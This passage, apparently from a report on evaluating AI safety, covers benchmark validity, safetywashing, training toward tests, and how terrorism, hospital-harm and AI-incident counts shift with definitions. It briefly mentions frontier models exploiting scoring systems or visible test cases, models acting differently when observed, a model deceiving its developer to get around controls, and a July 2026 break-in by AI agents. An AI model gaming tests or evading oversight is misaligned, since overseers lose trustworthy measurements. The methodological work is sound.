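| Compares scores with harm in use | The score predicts no kind of harm | Each test predicts its own kind |

No single row can show that a test measures what it is named for. A test may give the same ranking in every format and still measure the wrong thing. Tests can't be grouped by their definitions if nobody wrote those definitions down, and Desai and colleagues had to infer many of their groups from a few phrases in the original papers. That may have lowered the agreement they found, since a broad label such as "refusal" can cover tests with quite different aims.

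For some measures, agreement among the parts isn't desirable. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. These signs don't have to rise and fall together, because the total summarises the baby's overall condition rather than one hidden trait. A safety index could work in the same way. Its makers would have to defend their choice of parts and weights by comparing rival definitions of safety, but a weak correlation between the parts would not count against the index.

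### When a safety score follows capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the amount of computing used in training. A companion post, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, puts the proportion with a high correlation at around half. The researchers warned that such scores permit "safetywashing", the problem suspected with test A in the five-model example, in which people present an improvement in capability as an advance in safety.

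Later work found a clear case of the problem in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly on average with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy was also the only bias benchmark they found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ has a bias score too, based on whether a model's errors follow the stereotype, but developers report it less often.

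In the same study, however, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour taken together correlated only slightly more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. The averages differed by 0.04, ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. This is to be expected from WMDP, because models that know more get more of the dangerous answers right. A developer can't improve its score on such a test by making its model more capable.

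Capability tests are also hard to tell apart from one another. In Desai and colleagues' data, two reasoning tests agreed no better on average than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores with standard statistical methods often reflect little more than model size. The largest open model that Desai and colleagues tested had more than a thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. Across such a range, scores on almost any test that rewards correct answers will follow size to some extent. The warning about safetywashing is therefore well supported for particular tests, but an evaluator has to check each one.

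A safety score that rises with general capability may still reflect a real gain in safety. If a new chatbot recommends fewer dangerous doses because it knows more medicine, its patients are safer. Ren and colleagues propose to define AI safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general capability. This makes sense for a funder who wants to support work that wouldn't happen anyway. An evaluator judging whether patients face less harm should count the gain, but shouldn't credit it to the developer's safety work or assume that it extends to other hazards, since the same medical knowledge could also help a poisoner.

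To find out whether a test detects anything besides capability, the evaluator can compare models of similar capability, or one model before and after safety training. If the safety score changes and the capability score doesn't, the test is responding to something else. A partial correlation, which removes the part of an agreement that a third ranking accounts for, does a similar job with existing data. For tests A and B in the five-model example, it is:

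(−0.1 − 0.8 × (−0.4)) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − (−0.4)²)) = 0.22 / 0.55 = 0.4

After controlling for capability, the two safety tests agree moderately well. Both may detect caution, while capability raises scores on A and lowers them on B, hiding their agreement. Five models are too few to establish this, but the calculation shows that a correlation of −0.1 isn't enough reason to discard both tests. Desai and colleagues did not control for capability in this way, but say that future work could.

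### Predicting harm in use

The predictive check comes closest to what most people want to know. In principle, an evaluator records several models' test scores at release and later compares them with the rate of harm among each model's users. If the models with better scores cause less harm, the test has predictive value.

Comparing models' safety scores with the harm they cause is hard because models differ in their users and in the filters around them, and either can change the rate of harm. For catastrophes the comparison is nearly impossible, because a hundred models with very different scores may all have caused none. Yu and colleagues found few attempts to link safety scores to outcomes. They name MEDFAIR, which links measures of fairness to established measures of clinical performance, as a notable exception. Without such a link, nobody knows how much a change in score changes the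 harm. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, its users may see half as much abuse, or nearly the same amount.

As a partial substitute, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate on a test by how often people make that kind of request, according to a collection of real chatbot conversations. In their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, the model failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, a ratio of about 7. But about one real request in 2,000 concerned self-harm, compared with one in 17 for sexual content. Multiplying the two gives roughly one failure per 91,000 requests for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content, a ratio of about 800. (The paper prints a lower result for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

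Models with the same score on a safety test can differ greatly in how much harm they might cause. Yu and colleagues also built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

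Both calculations improve on a score alone, but they assume that a model fails as often with real users as it does in the test. A predictive check would have to examine that assumption, since a real teenager may write nothing like the test's prompts. In the mental health test, a language model graded the answers, and it matched an expert's judgement on 77% of a sample of 30. Yu and colleagues present the results as possible exposure and don't claim to have observed any clinical harm.

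### Training toward the test

Even a test that passes all four checks can stop working once developers try to do well on it, an effect usually called Goodhart's law. A test contains a small sample of the situations that matter, and its score is informative as long as a model behaves in the sample much as it does elsewhere. Training a model on the sample, or on close copies of it, changes its behaviour there more than anywhere else.

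Suppose a model refuses 70% of the harmful prompts in a public test and 70% of a fresh set that other people wrote. The developer then trains it on prompts that resemble the public ones, and afterwards it refuses 95% of the public prompts and 76% of the fresh ones. Anyone who sees only the public test will report a gain of 25 points, when the gain on unfamiliar prompts was 6.

Safety scores can overstate a model's safety even when nobody cheats. If a company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score, part of that version's lead is luck and won't carry over to real use. The convergent check can also miss the problem. If developers train toward several public tests at once, scores on all of them will rise, and the tests will seem to confirm one another.

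The best-known cases involve tests of capability. Branford and Kraft describe suspicions that developers tailor their systems to SWE-bench, a coding test, by training on examples that closely resemble its problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and then advertised its o3 model's results on it, with only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Developers have a similar incentive with safety tests wherever a good score helps them release a product, though these cases don't show that they have done the same there.

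A model can also exploit a test directly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report on frontier models that exploited the scoring system or visible test cases instead of completing the task. If a model behaves differently when it appears to be under observation, a safety test may give too favourable a result even with fresh prompts.

Old tests also lose their ability to distinguish models. Ulurmak and Kurban report a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the leading systems' scores were too close for the differences to mean much. The three HELM Safety datasets with pass rates above 90% have the same problem. Saturation doesn't prove that anyone trained toward a test, since the models may really have improved. But a test that nearly every model passes can't measure much further improvement.

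The most useful protection is a private set of items, written to the same definition as the public ones and replaced regularly. The evaluator gives both sets to every model and tracks the gap between the scores. If the gap widens from one year to the next, the public score has become less reliable, and the report should use the private score instead. A harder new set can make an unchanged model look less safe, so the evaluator also needs to run the old and new items side by side at each replacement.

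## Counting harmful events and keeping the counts comparable

Attacks, injuries and accidents are closer to what people mean by harm than any test score is, but a count of them depends on which events people decide to include and how they find them. If either changes, the total can change even when what happens in the world has not, much as a harder set of test items can make an unchanged model look worse.

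### The filters behind the 2004 figures

In 2004 the US National Counterterrorism Center recorded 3,195 incidents that met the legal definition of terrorism. According to Wigle, in *Introducing the Worldwide Incidents Tracking System (WITS)*, only 651 of them qualified for the government's annual list. To qualify, an attack had to be both "international", meaning that it involved the citizens or territory of more than one country, and "significant", which in practice meant that it killed or seriously injured somebody or did about $10,000 of damage.

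The "international" filter excluded the Philippine ferry and one of the two Russian airliners. The other airliner bombing counted only because at least one Israeli was on board. Accounts differ on who was aboard. Wigle mentions two Israelis, while John Brennan, then the center's interim director, mentioned a single dual citizen when he testified at the House Committee on International Relations hearing *Reviewing the State Department's Annual Report on Terrorism* (2005).

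The "significant" filter was hard to apply in Turkey, where bombs damaged four cash machines belonging to one bank in May 2004. The damage probably exceeded $10,000 in total, but not at any single machine. The bombings counted as one significant attack if analysts could show they were coordinated, and as none otherwise. Merging them would therefore have raised the total, although merging attacks usually lowers it.

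Every count needs a rule about what makes one event. Wigle points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 could be counted as one, two, three or four events. On one morning in August 2005, 450 to 500 small bombs went off across Bangladesh, and the center recorded a single incident because the bombers had coordinated them. Counting each bomb would have raised that year's world total by about 4%, and Bangladesh's total by a much larger percentage.

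### The faulty report for 2003

The center built its new system because the previous year's figures were badly wrong. In April 2004 the State Department reported 190 international terrorist attacks in 2003, the fewest since 1969 and 45% below the number in 2001. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage called the report "clear evidence that we are prevailing in the fight".

The economist Alan Krueger and the political scientist David Laitin checked the list of attacks at the back of the report and found that it stopped on 11 November, so it missed four attacks in Turkey later that month (*"Misunderestimating" Terrorism*, 2004). Those bombings hit two synagogues, a bank and the British consulate, and killed 62 people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

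Krueger and Laitin also noticed that the number of "significant" attacks was at a 20-year high. If the 2003 total of 190 was 45% below the 2001 total, there must have been about 345 attacks in 2001. They give 124 significant attacks for 2001, and the report listed 169 for 2003, so "nonsignificant" attacks had apparently dropped from about 220 to 21. The entire announced fall came from attacks that the department itself considered minor. It had not listed those attacks, so nobody outside the department could check the count.

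In June the department raised the number of attacks to 208 and the number of deaths from 307 to 625 (RFE/RL, 2004). Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged that the corrected total was slightly above the 198 attacks of 2002, in a briefing reproduced in History News Network's *State Department Releases Revised Version of 2003 "Patterns of Global Terrorism"* (2004). Total attacks were still about 40% below their 2001 level, but significant attacks had risen by 41% since then. Even with the corrected figures, whether terrorism had risen or fallen since 2001 depended on whether one counted all attacks or only significant ones.

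The errors had mundane causes. A new organisation had taken over the work, the employee responsible for the database had left without a replacement, and the panel that classified attacks had different members from meeting to meeting. Krueger and Laitin accept that nobody planned the mistakes, but reasonably add that officials would probably have caught errors that made their record look worse. An evaluator can guard against this bias by checking welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones.

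### From 208 attacks to 11,111

For 2004, the center replaced three part-time staff with ten full-time ones. The count rose from 175 to 651, even though the "international" and "significant" filters stayed in place. The center attributed the increase mainly to its methods and extra staff, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Country Reports on Terrorism-2005* (2005). Brennan said the clearest example was Kashmir, where a proper search in 2003 would have found far more attacks. He told Congress that nobody could meaningfully compare the two years. This was a series break, a point where a new definition or method makes earlier and later figures incomparable.

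The center then dropped both filters, and its total for 2005 was 11,111. Waxman (2006), in *The Bush Administration's Data on Global Terrorism in 2005*, compared this with the 208 attacks of 2003 and reported an increase of over 5,000%. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, had helped to expose the faulty report, but his comparison crossed two series breaks. When officials objected, he replied that they had been happy to compare years when the numbers were falling, and that they had ignored Laitin's advice to recalculate the previous five years whenever the rules changed. Both are good criticisms of the government, but neither makes the percentage right. Waxman also cited an independent database in which attacks rose from 1,898 to 4,924 over the same period, an increase to about 2.6 times the 2003 level, compared with 53 times in the government's figures.

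Figures for a single year can also mix counting rules. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reports a Surge in Global Terrorism* (2006) gave 3,168 attacks and 1,907 deaths for 2004. The attacks come from the broad count, but the deaths almost certainly belong to the 651 attacks that passed the filters, since the center's later figures show about 4,700 deaths that year just from attacks that killed ten or more people. Dividing deaths by attacks gives 0.6 for 2004 and 1.3 for 2005, which might lead a reader to conclude that terrorists had become twice as deadly.

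Those later figures come from Russell Travers, the center's deputy director, who testified at the hearing in the House Committee on International Relations' *Reviewing the State Department's Annual Report on Terrorism* (2006). He compared the two years using only attacks that killed at least ten people:

| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in Iraq | about 65 | about 150 |
| Deaths in those attacks | 1,700 | 3,400 |
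| Attacks in the rest of the world | about 70 | about 70 |
| Deaths in those attacks | 3,000 | 1,500 |

This comparison is much more reliable because journalists report massacres prominently, so a small staff is likely to find them as easily as a large one. It shows that the situation worsened severely in Iraq while deaths fell elsewhere, which the jump to 11,111 had hidden. But it leaves out small attacks, and Travers warned against inferring a trend from two years of data.

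### Suicide attacks in two databases

The Global Terrorism Database covers a much longer period, and its criteria let readers apply their own definitions. In 2014 its figures for suicide attacks conflicted with those of the Chicago Project on Security and Terrorism, a University of Chicago research group.

| Suicide attacks | 2007 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | 359 | 619 | Up 72% |
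| Chicago database | 521 | 423 | Down 19% |

In Good Authority's *Government data exaggerate the increase in terrorist attacks* (2014), Robert Pape, who heads the Chicago project, and his colleagues blamed changes in how the other team collected its data. They argued that the Global Terrorism Database had severely undercounted the violence of the Iraq war and then become much better at finding attacks, and nobody had searched 2007 again using the 2013 methods.

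START's *History of the GTD* explains that researchers gathered the Global Terrorism Database's data for 1998 to 2007 mostly after the fact, when some news sources had disappeared. Another team covered April 2008 to October 2011, and START's staff took over in November 2011. A comparison of 2007 with 2013 therefore spans two changes of team and method.

*The Benefits and Drawbacks of Methodological Advancements in Data Collection and Coding* describes START's later change. START's software downloaded about 1.3 million news articles a day and discarded duplicates and irrelevant stories, leaving about 550 for people to read. The number of sources used to compile a year of attacks rose from about 300 to more than 1,500. START warned that comparing 2011 with 2012 probably overstated the increase in attacks. But some of the increase was real. Attacks in Nigeria rose from 173 to 597 as the armed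 group Boko Haram expanded, and START notes that the worldwide rise began before it changed its methods.

The Global Terrorism Database team replied on Good Authority that the two series were remarkably similar, with a correlation of 0.88 for 1983 to 2013 and 0.94 for 2003 to 2011. The Chicago researchers required two sources and the attacker's death, and they included suicide attacks that didn't meet the database's definition of terrorism. The database required only one source and included attackers who were stopped before they could detonate their explosives. The team found the trends even closer after adjusting for these differences, especially in 2012 and 2013.

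The correlations don't refute Pape's objection, because two series can rise and fall together for decades while one slowly gains on the other. In 2007 the Global Terrorism Database had 69 suicide attacks for every 100 in the Chicago database, and in 2013 it had 146. The period with the higher correlation also ends in 2011, before the change of method Pape objected to. The adjusted comparison is better evidence, and a table of adjusted counts for 2007 and 2013 would have been more informative than the correlations. The team argued more convincingly that the Chicago researchers also depend on news reports, which the internet has made easier to find, so keeping the same rule for 30 years doesn't guarantee finding the same share of attacks.

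In Good Authority's *How to fix the flaws in the Global Terrorism Database*, Pape and his colleagues asked START to split its data into four files, collect one year by both the old and new methods, and mark the changes on every graph. START's team replied in Good Authority's *Global terrorism data show that the reach of terrorism is expanding* (2014) that it had once kept separate files and had spent two years merging them. It also said that no amount of money would bring back lost news. After the original index cards for 1993 went missing, its most recent attempt had recovered only about 15% of the cases. Lost news is a convincing objection to recounting 2007, but a weak one to counting a current year both ways, because the newspapers of 2012 were all available that year.

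The team also proposed counting the countries with more than ten successful suicide attacks. In both databases, that count rose from three in 2007 to seven in 2013. Suicide attacks had therefore spread, though this measure doesn't show whether their total number increased.

### Harm to hospital patients

Hospitals' "patient safety" records are far better than newspaper reports of distant bombings, but their most quoted figure still depends on a judgement that reviewers find very hard to make. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine extrapolated from two regional studies to estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Most of that range comes from a difference in how often injuries caused by care led to death, which was 13.6% in the New York study and 6.6% in the study of Utah and Colorado.

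Medical care can cause a death that better care would not have prevented. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* reviewed the evidence behind an estimate of such errors' death toll and found good support for the overall rate of injuries. But the original studies had not defined a preventable injury or formally tested whether reviewers agreed on which injuries were preventable.

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this in 2001. They used 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans, by 14 specialists in internal medicine, as *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) describes. The answer depended heavily on the question:

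| Judgement about the deaths | Share |
|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable | 22.7% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6% |
| With the best care, the patient would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health | 0.5% |

KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* gives the two higher figures. The lowest figure also includes a statistical correction for considerable disagreement among reviewers, whose reliability was 0.34 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

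Disagreement among reviewers can raise a count as well as make it less precise. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly calling an unpreventable death preventable, and a hospital counts any death that at least one reviewer flags. With one reviewer, it will wrongly count 5% of unpreventable deaths. With three independent reviewers, it will wrongly count about 14%, so adding reviewers may make preventable deaths appear to rise.

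The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) published a critic's reply to Hayward and Hofer. The critic suspected that some reviewers wanted to show that things were not as bad as people said, and made the reasonable point that Hayward and Hofer's 6% was still close to the 8% in an earlier study. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether a death counts as preventable if better care would have delayed it only by weeks, and more careful reviewing can't settle that.

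Later work found the same difficulty. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, physicians reviewed each of 480 deaths four times. They classed one death in 12 as possibly preventable, but a single reviewer had a 50% chance of giving such a death the lowest preventability rating. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) report in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* that the ratio of a hospital's total deaths to the number expected for similar patients, which avoids this judgement, doesn't accurately measure preventable deaths either.

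Reviewers agree much more on whether care harmed a patient at all, so counts of harm are a sounder basis for a trend. In *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care*, Landrigan and colleagues (2010) counted harms to find out whether hospitals were becoming safer. They sampled 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007. Reviewers employed by the hospitals found 588 harms, about 25 per 100 admissions.

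The rate of harm fell by an estimated 1% a year, with an interval from a 6% fall to a 4% rise. Over five years, that interval compounds to between a fall of about 27% and a rise of about 22%, so the study found no clear improvement but could have missed a substantial one. When outside reviewers counted only preventable harms, the estimated rate fell by 8% a year, or about a third over five years, but this narrowly missed statistical significance.

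Newer results are more encouraging where the method stayed the same. Eldridge and colleagues (2022) tracked the same 21 kinds of harm in US hospitals from 2010 to 2019. Among patients admitted with heart attacks, these harms fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 discharges, with similar falls among patients who had heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery. Bates and colleagues (2023) found harm in nearly 24% of admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, while the New York study had found it in 3.7% of admissions in 1984. These two rates are not directly comparable, because the later reviewers used a broader definition of harm, had fuller records, and searched them more systematically.

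### What counts as an AI incident

Methods for counting harm from AI are much less settled than those hospitals use. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

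The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident". It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, is broader and accepts alleged harms and near harms that someone links to an AI system.

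Five invented cases show how these rules differ:

| Event | OECD | EU | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and the patient notices in time | Hazard | No | Yes, as a near harm |
| The patient takes the dose and dies | Incident | Yes | Yes |
| A hiring program unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race | Incident | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal €300 | Incident | Probably not | Yes |
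| A newspaper alleges that an AI system caused a crash, and investigators later blame the brakes | Neither | No | Yes, at first |

The EU's term also determines what companies are legally required to report to regulators, so a count of these reports will depend on which companies must report and how well they comply. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some events in which nobody was harmed, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

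Public databases also find events in different ways. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide which to accept and which describe the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news and group articles. It has listed several hundred incidents and hazards in one month, about as many as the AI Incident Database has added in a year. If the OECD changes the software, it can create a series break even if its definition stays the same. Both databases have to decide what counts as one event. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could be recorded as one incident or as one for each agent involved.

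### Allowing for use and reporting

Stanford University's AI Index (2025) reports 233 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, 56% more than in 2023. AI systems may have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them, and journalists were paying more attention. Dividing incidents by the number of users helps account for the growth in use. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from about 100 million in late 2023 to about 300 million a year later. If overall AI use had grown at the same rate, incidents per user would have fallen by nearly half.

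That calculation is too crude to publish, because the database includes incidents involving driverless cars, face recognition and frauds whose victims have never used a chatbot. A good denominator is the number of times the particular harm could have happened. For driverless cars, that might be miles driven on similar roads, and for bad medical advice, the number of conversations in which somebody asks about treatment. Developers have the conversation counts but outsiders usually don't, so an evaluator may have to ask for them.

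The total number of harms matters even when the evaluator has a rate. If the harm per conversation halves while conversations triple, the product is safer to use, but 50% more people come to harm. A buyer choosing a chatbot needs the rate, while a health minister planning for the consequences also needs the total.

A denominator can't correct for changes in reporting. If two databases collect incidents independently, the overlap between them gives a rough check. Suppose one has 200 incidents, the other has 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were 150/0.3, or 500, in total. The next year the databases have 300 and 225, with 135 in both. The same calculation gives 300 × 225/135, or 500 again. Each database grew by half although the estimated total stayed the same, so the growth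 came from better reporting.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works less well for incidents because both databases depend on the same newspapers, so a case in one is more likely to appear in the other. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimated trend is still sound if this dependence stays about the same from year to year.

Where an evaluator has access to records, a fixed sample is better than either correction. A developer could draw 1,000 conversations at random every quarter, with privacy protections, and have reviewers look for harm as Landrigan's reviewers did in hospital files. The reviewers should see conversations from different years in a shuffled order. If they read the years in order, later years can look more dangerous because the reviewers have become better at finding harm. In *Adverse event detection by medical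 record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee that examined the same records twice found more harm the second time.

### Preparing for a change of rules

Evaluators will sometimes need to change their rules, as the US government did after the ferry attack, but they can do several things to keep the series usable.

Anyone who counts harmful events should publish their rule for what to include, say what makes up a single event, and list every event they counted. Krueger and Laitin caught the errors in the U.S. State Department's terrorism figures for 2003 because the significant attacks were listed, but they couldn't check the minor attacks without a similar list.

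They should also keep every old version of the data. The broad count for 2004 was 3,192 when officials released it, according to JURIST's *US terror center reports 3000+ terror attacks worldwide in 2004* (2005). It was 3,168 in press reports the next year and 3,195 in Wigle's article. These small differences probably reflect ordinary corrections, but without dated copies nobody can tell a correction from a change in the counting rules. Wigle sensibly gives the date he took his figures from the database.

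When the counting rule changes, the evaluator should score at least one period under both the old and new rules, as with a rewritten capability threshold. This takes little extra work if staff record more than they count, as Wigle's team did, because they can apply both rules to the same records.

Recounting old cases is the most thorough remedy, but it works better when a counting rule has been narrowed than when it has been widened. According to START, 17 coders for the Global Terrorism Database spent about nine months in 2008 reviewing every incident from before 1998 under the newer criteria and removing those that didn't meet them. That kind of review needs only the existing records, whereas applying a wider rule means finding events that nobody recorded at the time, which rarely succeeds, as the lost files of 1993 show.

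### Splicing the old series to the new

If nobody can recount the old cases, a period covered by both counts can be used to convert one series to the scale of the other, which is called splicing. In 2004 the broad count was 3,195 and the filtered count was 651, a ratio of 4.9. The 2003 data include only a filtered count, 175. Multiplying it by 4.9 gives an estimate of about 860 attacks of all kinds.

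The estimate of 860 for 2003 is a much better starting point than Waxman's 208, but the splice corrects only for the filters and not for the extra staff, so 860 is roughly what three part-time workers would have found without filters. The ratio is also uncertain, because Wigle warns in a note that the 2004 data are "relatively soft" for attacks that failed the filters, since 2004 was a transition year. If analysts missed a third of those attacks, the true ratio was about 6.9 and the estimate for 2003 rises to about 1,200.

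The most serious weakness is that a constant ratio works only if the mix of attacks stays constant. In the invented example below, victims often include foreigners in region A but seldom do in region B, so a larger share of region A's attacks pass the "international" filter.

| | Filtered count, overlap year | Broad count, overlap year | Ratio | Filtered count, earlier year | Estimated broad count, earlier year |
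|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 50 | 100 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Region B | 50 | 500 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 600 | 6 | 100 | 280 |

An evaluator who applies the overall ratio of 6 to the earlier year gets 600 attacks and reports no change. Separate ratios for the two regions give 280 attacks for that year, so attacks more than doubled. The overall ratio fails because violence moved from a region where the filter catches half the attacks to one where it catches a tenth.

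Attacks by Iraqis on Iraqis also failed the "international" filter, so the ratio in Iraq was probably well above 4.9. Large attacks there more than doubled between 2004 and 2005, so dividing the 11,111 attacks of 2005 by 4.9 probably gives too high a count of international and significant ones, about 2,260. An evaluator with the incident records could calculate a ratio for Iraq and another for everywhere else.

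Separate ratios assume that the mix within each region stayed the same, and they become unreliable when a region has only a few attacks. A graph of a spliced series should therefore mark the break, show the estimated years as a range, and state the ratios used. If one plausible ratio makes the trend rise and another makes it fall, a gap in the line is better.

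## Testing whether progress holds under every definition in use

Even when the figures for two years are comparable, people who define the harm differently can draw opposite conclusions from them. Economists who study poverty have the same problem, because they rarely agree on the income below which a person counts as poor. Some stopped looking for the right poverty line and began checking whether poverty had risen or fallen at every line that anyone in the debate would accept.

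### Poverty without an agreed line

Atkinson (1987), in *On the Measurement of Poverty*, uses a dispute from 1920 to show that people have always disagreed about where to draw the poverty line. Arthur Bowley, a statistician who measured poverty in English towns and called his own poverty line "arbitrary, but intelligible", gave evidence for the employers at an inquiry into dockers' pay. The union leader Ernest Bevin bought the food in Bowley's minimum diet, brought in a plate with a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread, and asked whether that was enough breakfast for a man who carried heavy bags of grain all day.

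Atkinson's procedure starts with a range of poverty lines, from the lowest anyone would defend to the highest. The evaluator calculates the share of people below each line in both years being compared. If the share is higher in the later year at every line, the evaluator can conclude that poverty rose without settling which line is right.

He tried this on American figures, using poverty lines from half to one and a half times the official one. More people were poor in 1982 than in 1979 at every line, but the size of the increase varied, so he could say that poverty had risen but not give a single figure for how much. Between 1974 and 1979, the share of people who were poor did not change at the official line. It rose at lower lines and fell at higher ones, so people who preferred different lines could not agree on whether poverty had risen.

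Shorrocks and Foster stressed in *Poverty Orderings* (1988) that this can also happen between two countries. *Poverty orderings and welfare dominance* (1988) uses "poverty ordering" to mean a ranking that holds at every admissible poverty line. The general term for such a result is dominance, which means that one period or system does at least as well as another under every definition considered, and better under at least one.

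When different poverty lines give different results, the evaluator can sometimes still reach a verdict by asking a narrower question, such as how deep poverty is. Counting the poor treats somebody a dollar below the line the same as somebody with nothing, while the poverty deficit adds up how far below the line each poor person is. The deficit rose between 1974 and 1979 at the official line and at a range of lines on either side of it, because more people had very low incomes in 1979. An evaluator who thinks the depth of poverty matters can therefore conclude that poverty got worse across that range, even though counting the poor doesn't settle the question.

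### Counting events at every severity

The same check works for harm if the evaluator can rank events by severity. Let *N*(*x*) be the number of events in a year with severity *x* or worse. If severity means the number of deaths, *N*(10) is the number of events that killed at least ten people. If *N*(*x*) is no higher in the second year at any *x*, and lower at some, nobody can make the second year look worse by choosing a different cut-off.

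If this holds over the whole range of severity, it also settles the matter for people who prefer to give events points. Suppose somebody gives an attack 1 point if it kills one person, 3 points if it kills two, and 4 points if it kills three or more. Every fatal attack earns the first point, attacks with at least two deaths earn two more, and attacks with at least three earn another. The year's total is:

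1 × *N*(1) + 2 × *N*(2) + 1 × *N*(3)

If an event of severity *x* earns *w*(*x*) points, *w*(0) is zero, and *N*(*x*) is the number of events of severity *x* or worse, the total is the sum, over every *x*, of (*w*(*x*) − *w*(*x* − 1)) × *N*(*x*). As long as a worse event never earns fewer points than a milder one, none of the differences *w*(*x*) − *w*(*x* − 1) is negative. So if no *N*(*x*) has risen, the total can't have risen under any such scoring.

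Proving that progress holds under every definition requires checking every threshold in the range. Suppose everyone agrees to ignore attacks with fewer than ten deaths, and *N*(10), the number with at least ten, has fallen. Someone may still give extra weight to attacks with at least fifty deaths, so *N*(50) matters too. Atkinson similarly found that even if everyone agrees on the poverty line, the evaluator has to compare the two years at every income below it before claiming that a broad class of poverty measures would agree.

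Here is an invented case in which the check fails:

| Attacks with at least | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 100 | 80 | Down 20% |
| 10 deaths | 20 | 15 | Down 25% |
| 100 deaths | 2 | 3 | Up 50% |

The conclusion reverses at the highest cut-off. The State Department's corrected figures for 2003 also point in opposite directions depending on whether all attacks or only "significant" ones are counted.

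In the invented case, subtracting each row from the one above shows that the second year had 15 fewer attacks with 1 to 9 deaths, 6 fewer with 10 to 99, and one more with at least 100. Suppose, for simplicity, that each attack in these three bands killed 3, 30 and 300 people respectively. Deaths then rose by about 5%, from 1,380 to 1,455, while attacks fell by a fifth.

If each further death in an attack matters at least as much as the one before it, an attack with 300 deaths is at least ten times as bad as one with 30, and at least a hundred times as bad as one with 3. The 6 medium attacks that didn't happen then offset at most 60% of the harm from the additional large one, and the 15 small attacks offset at most another 15%. The second year was therefore worse for everyone who accepts this assumption, however steeply they weight large attacks. As with the poverty deficit, one further assumption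 settles the comparison. People who count every attack equally will reject it, but the remaining disagreement is only about whether a massacre matters more than one small attack, and by how much.

The verdict so far describes what happened. It doesn't establish whether the danger changed, because the reversal depends on one attack. If large attacks were equally likely in both years, at least three of the five would fall in the second year half the time. (A single attack of unprecedented size is a bigger problem when the evaluator tries to identify causes.) The fall from 100 to 80 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the underlying rate was constant and the attacks were independent, two years with 180 attacks between them would differ by 20 or more about one time in six. Real attacks come in campaigns, which makes large differences more common.

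Poverty researchers face the same problem when they work from surveys. In *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Dominance and for the Measurement of Poverty*, Davidson and Duclos (2000) worked out how much sampling error affects these comparisons and how to estimate the highest poverty line up to which a ranking can be asserted with confidence. A report on attacks can similarly state the highest cut-off at which there are enough events to support a trend, and list the few events above it individually.

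The cut-off check needs only a ranking of events by severity, not a number for each. A hospital could rank harms as temporary, permanent or fatal without saying how many temporary harms equal a death. The assumption about each further death requires numbers, so the hospital couldn't use it with this ranking. If people disagree about the order, as they might over whether one long disability is worse than many short ones, the evaluator can repeat the check with each order. But the check can't be done without some grading of severity, and most of the AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed have none.

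### Weighing a gain against a loss

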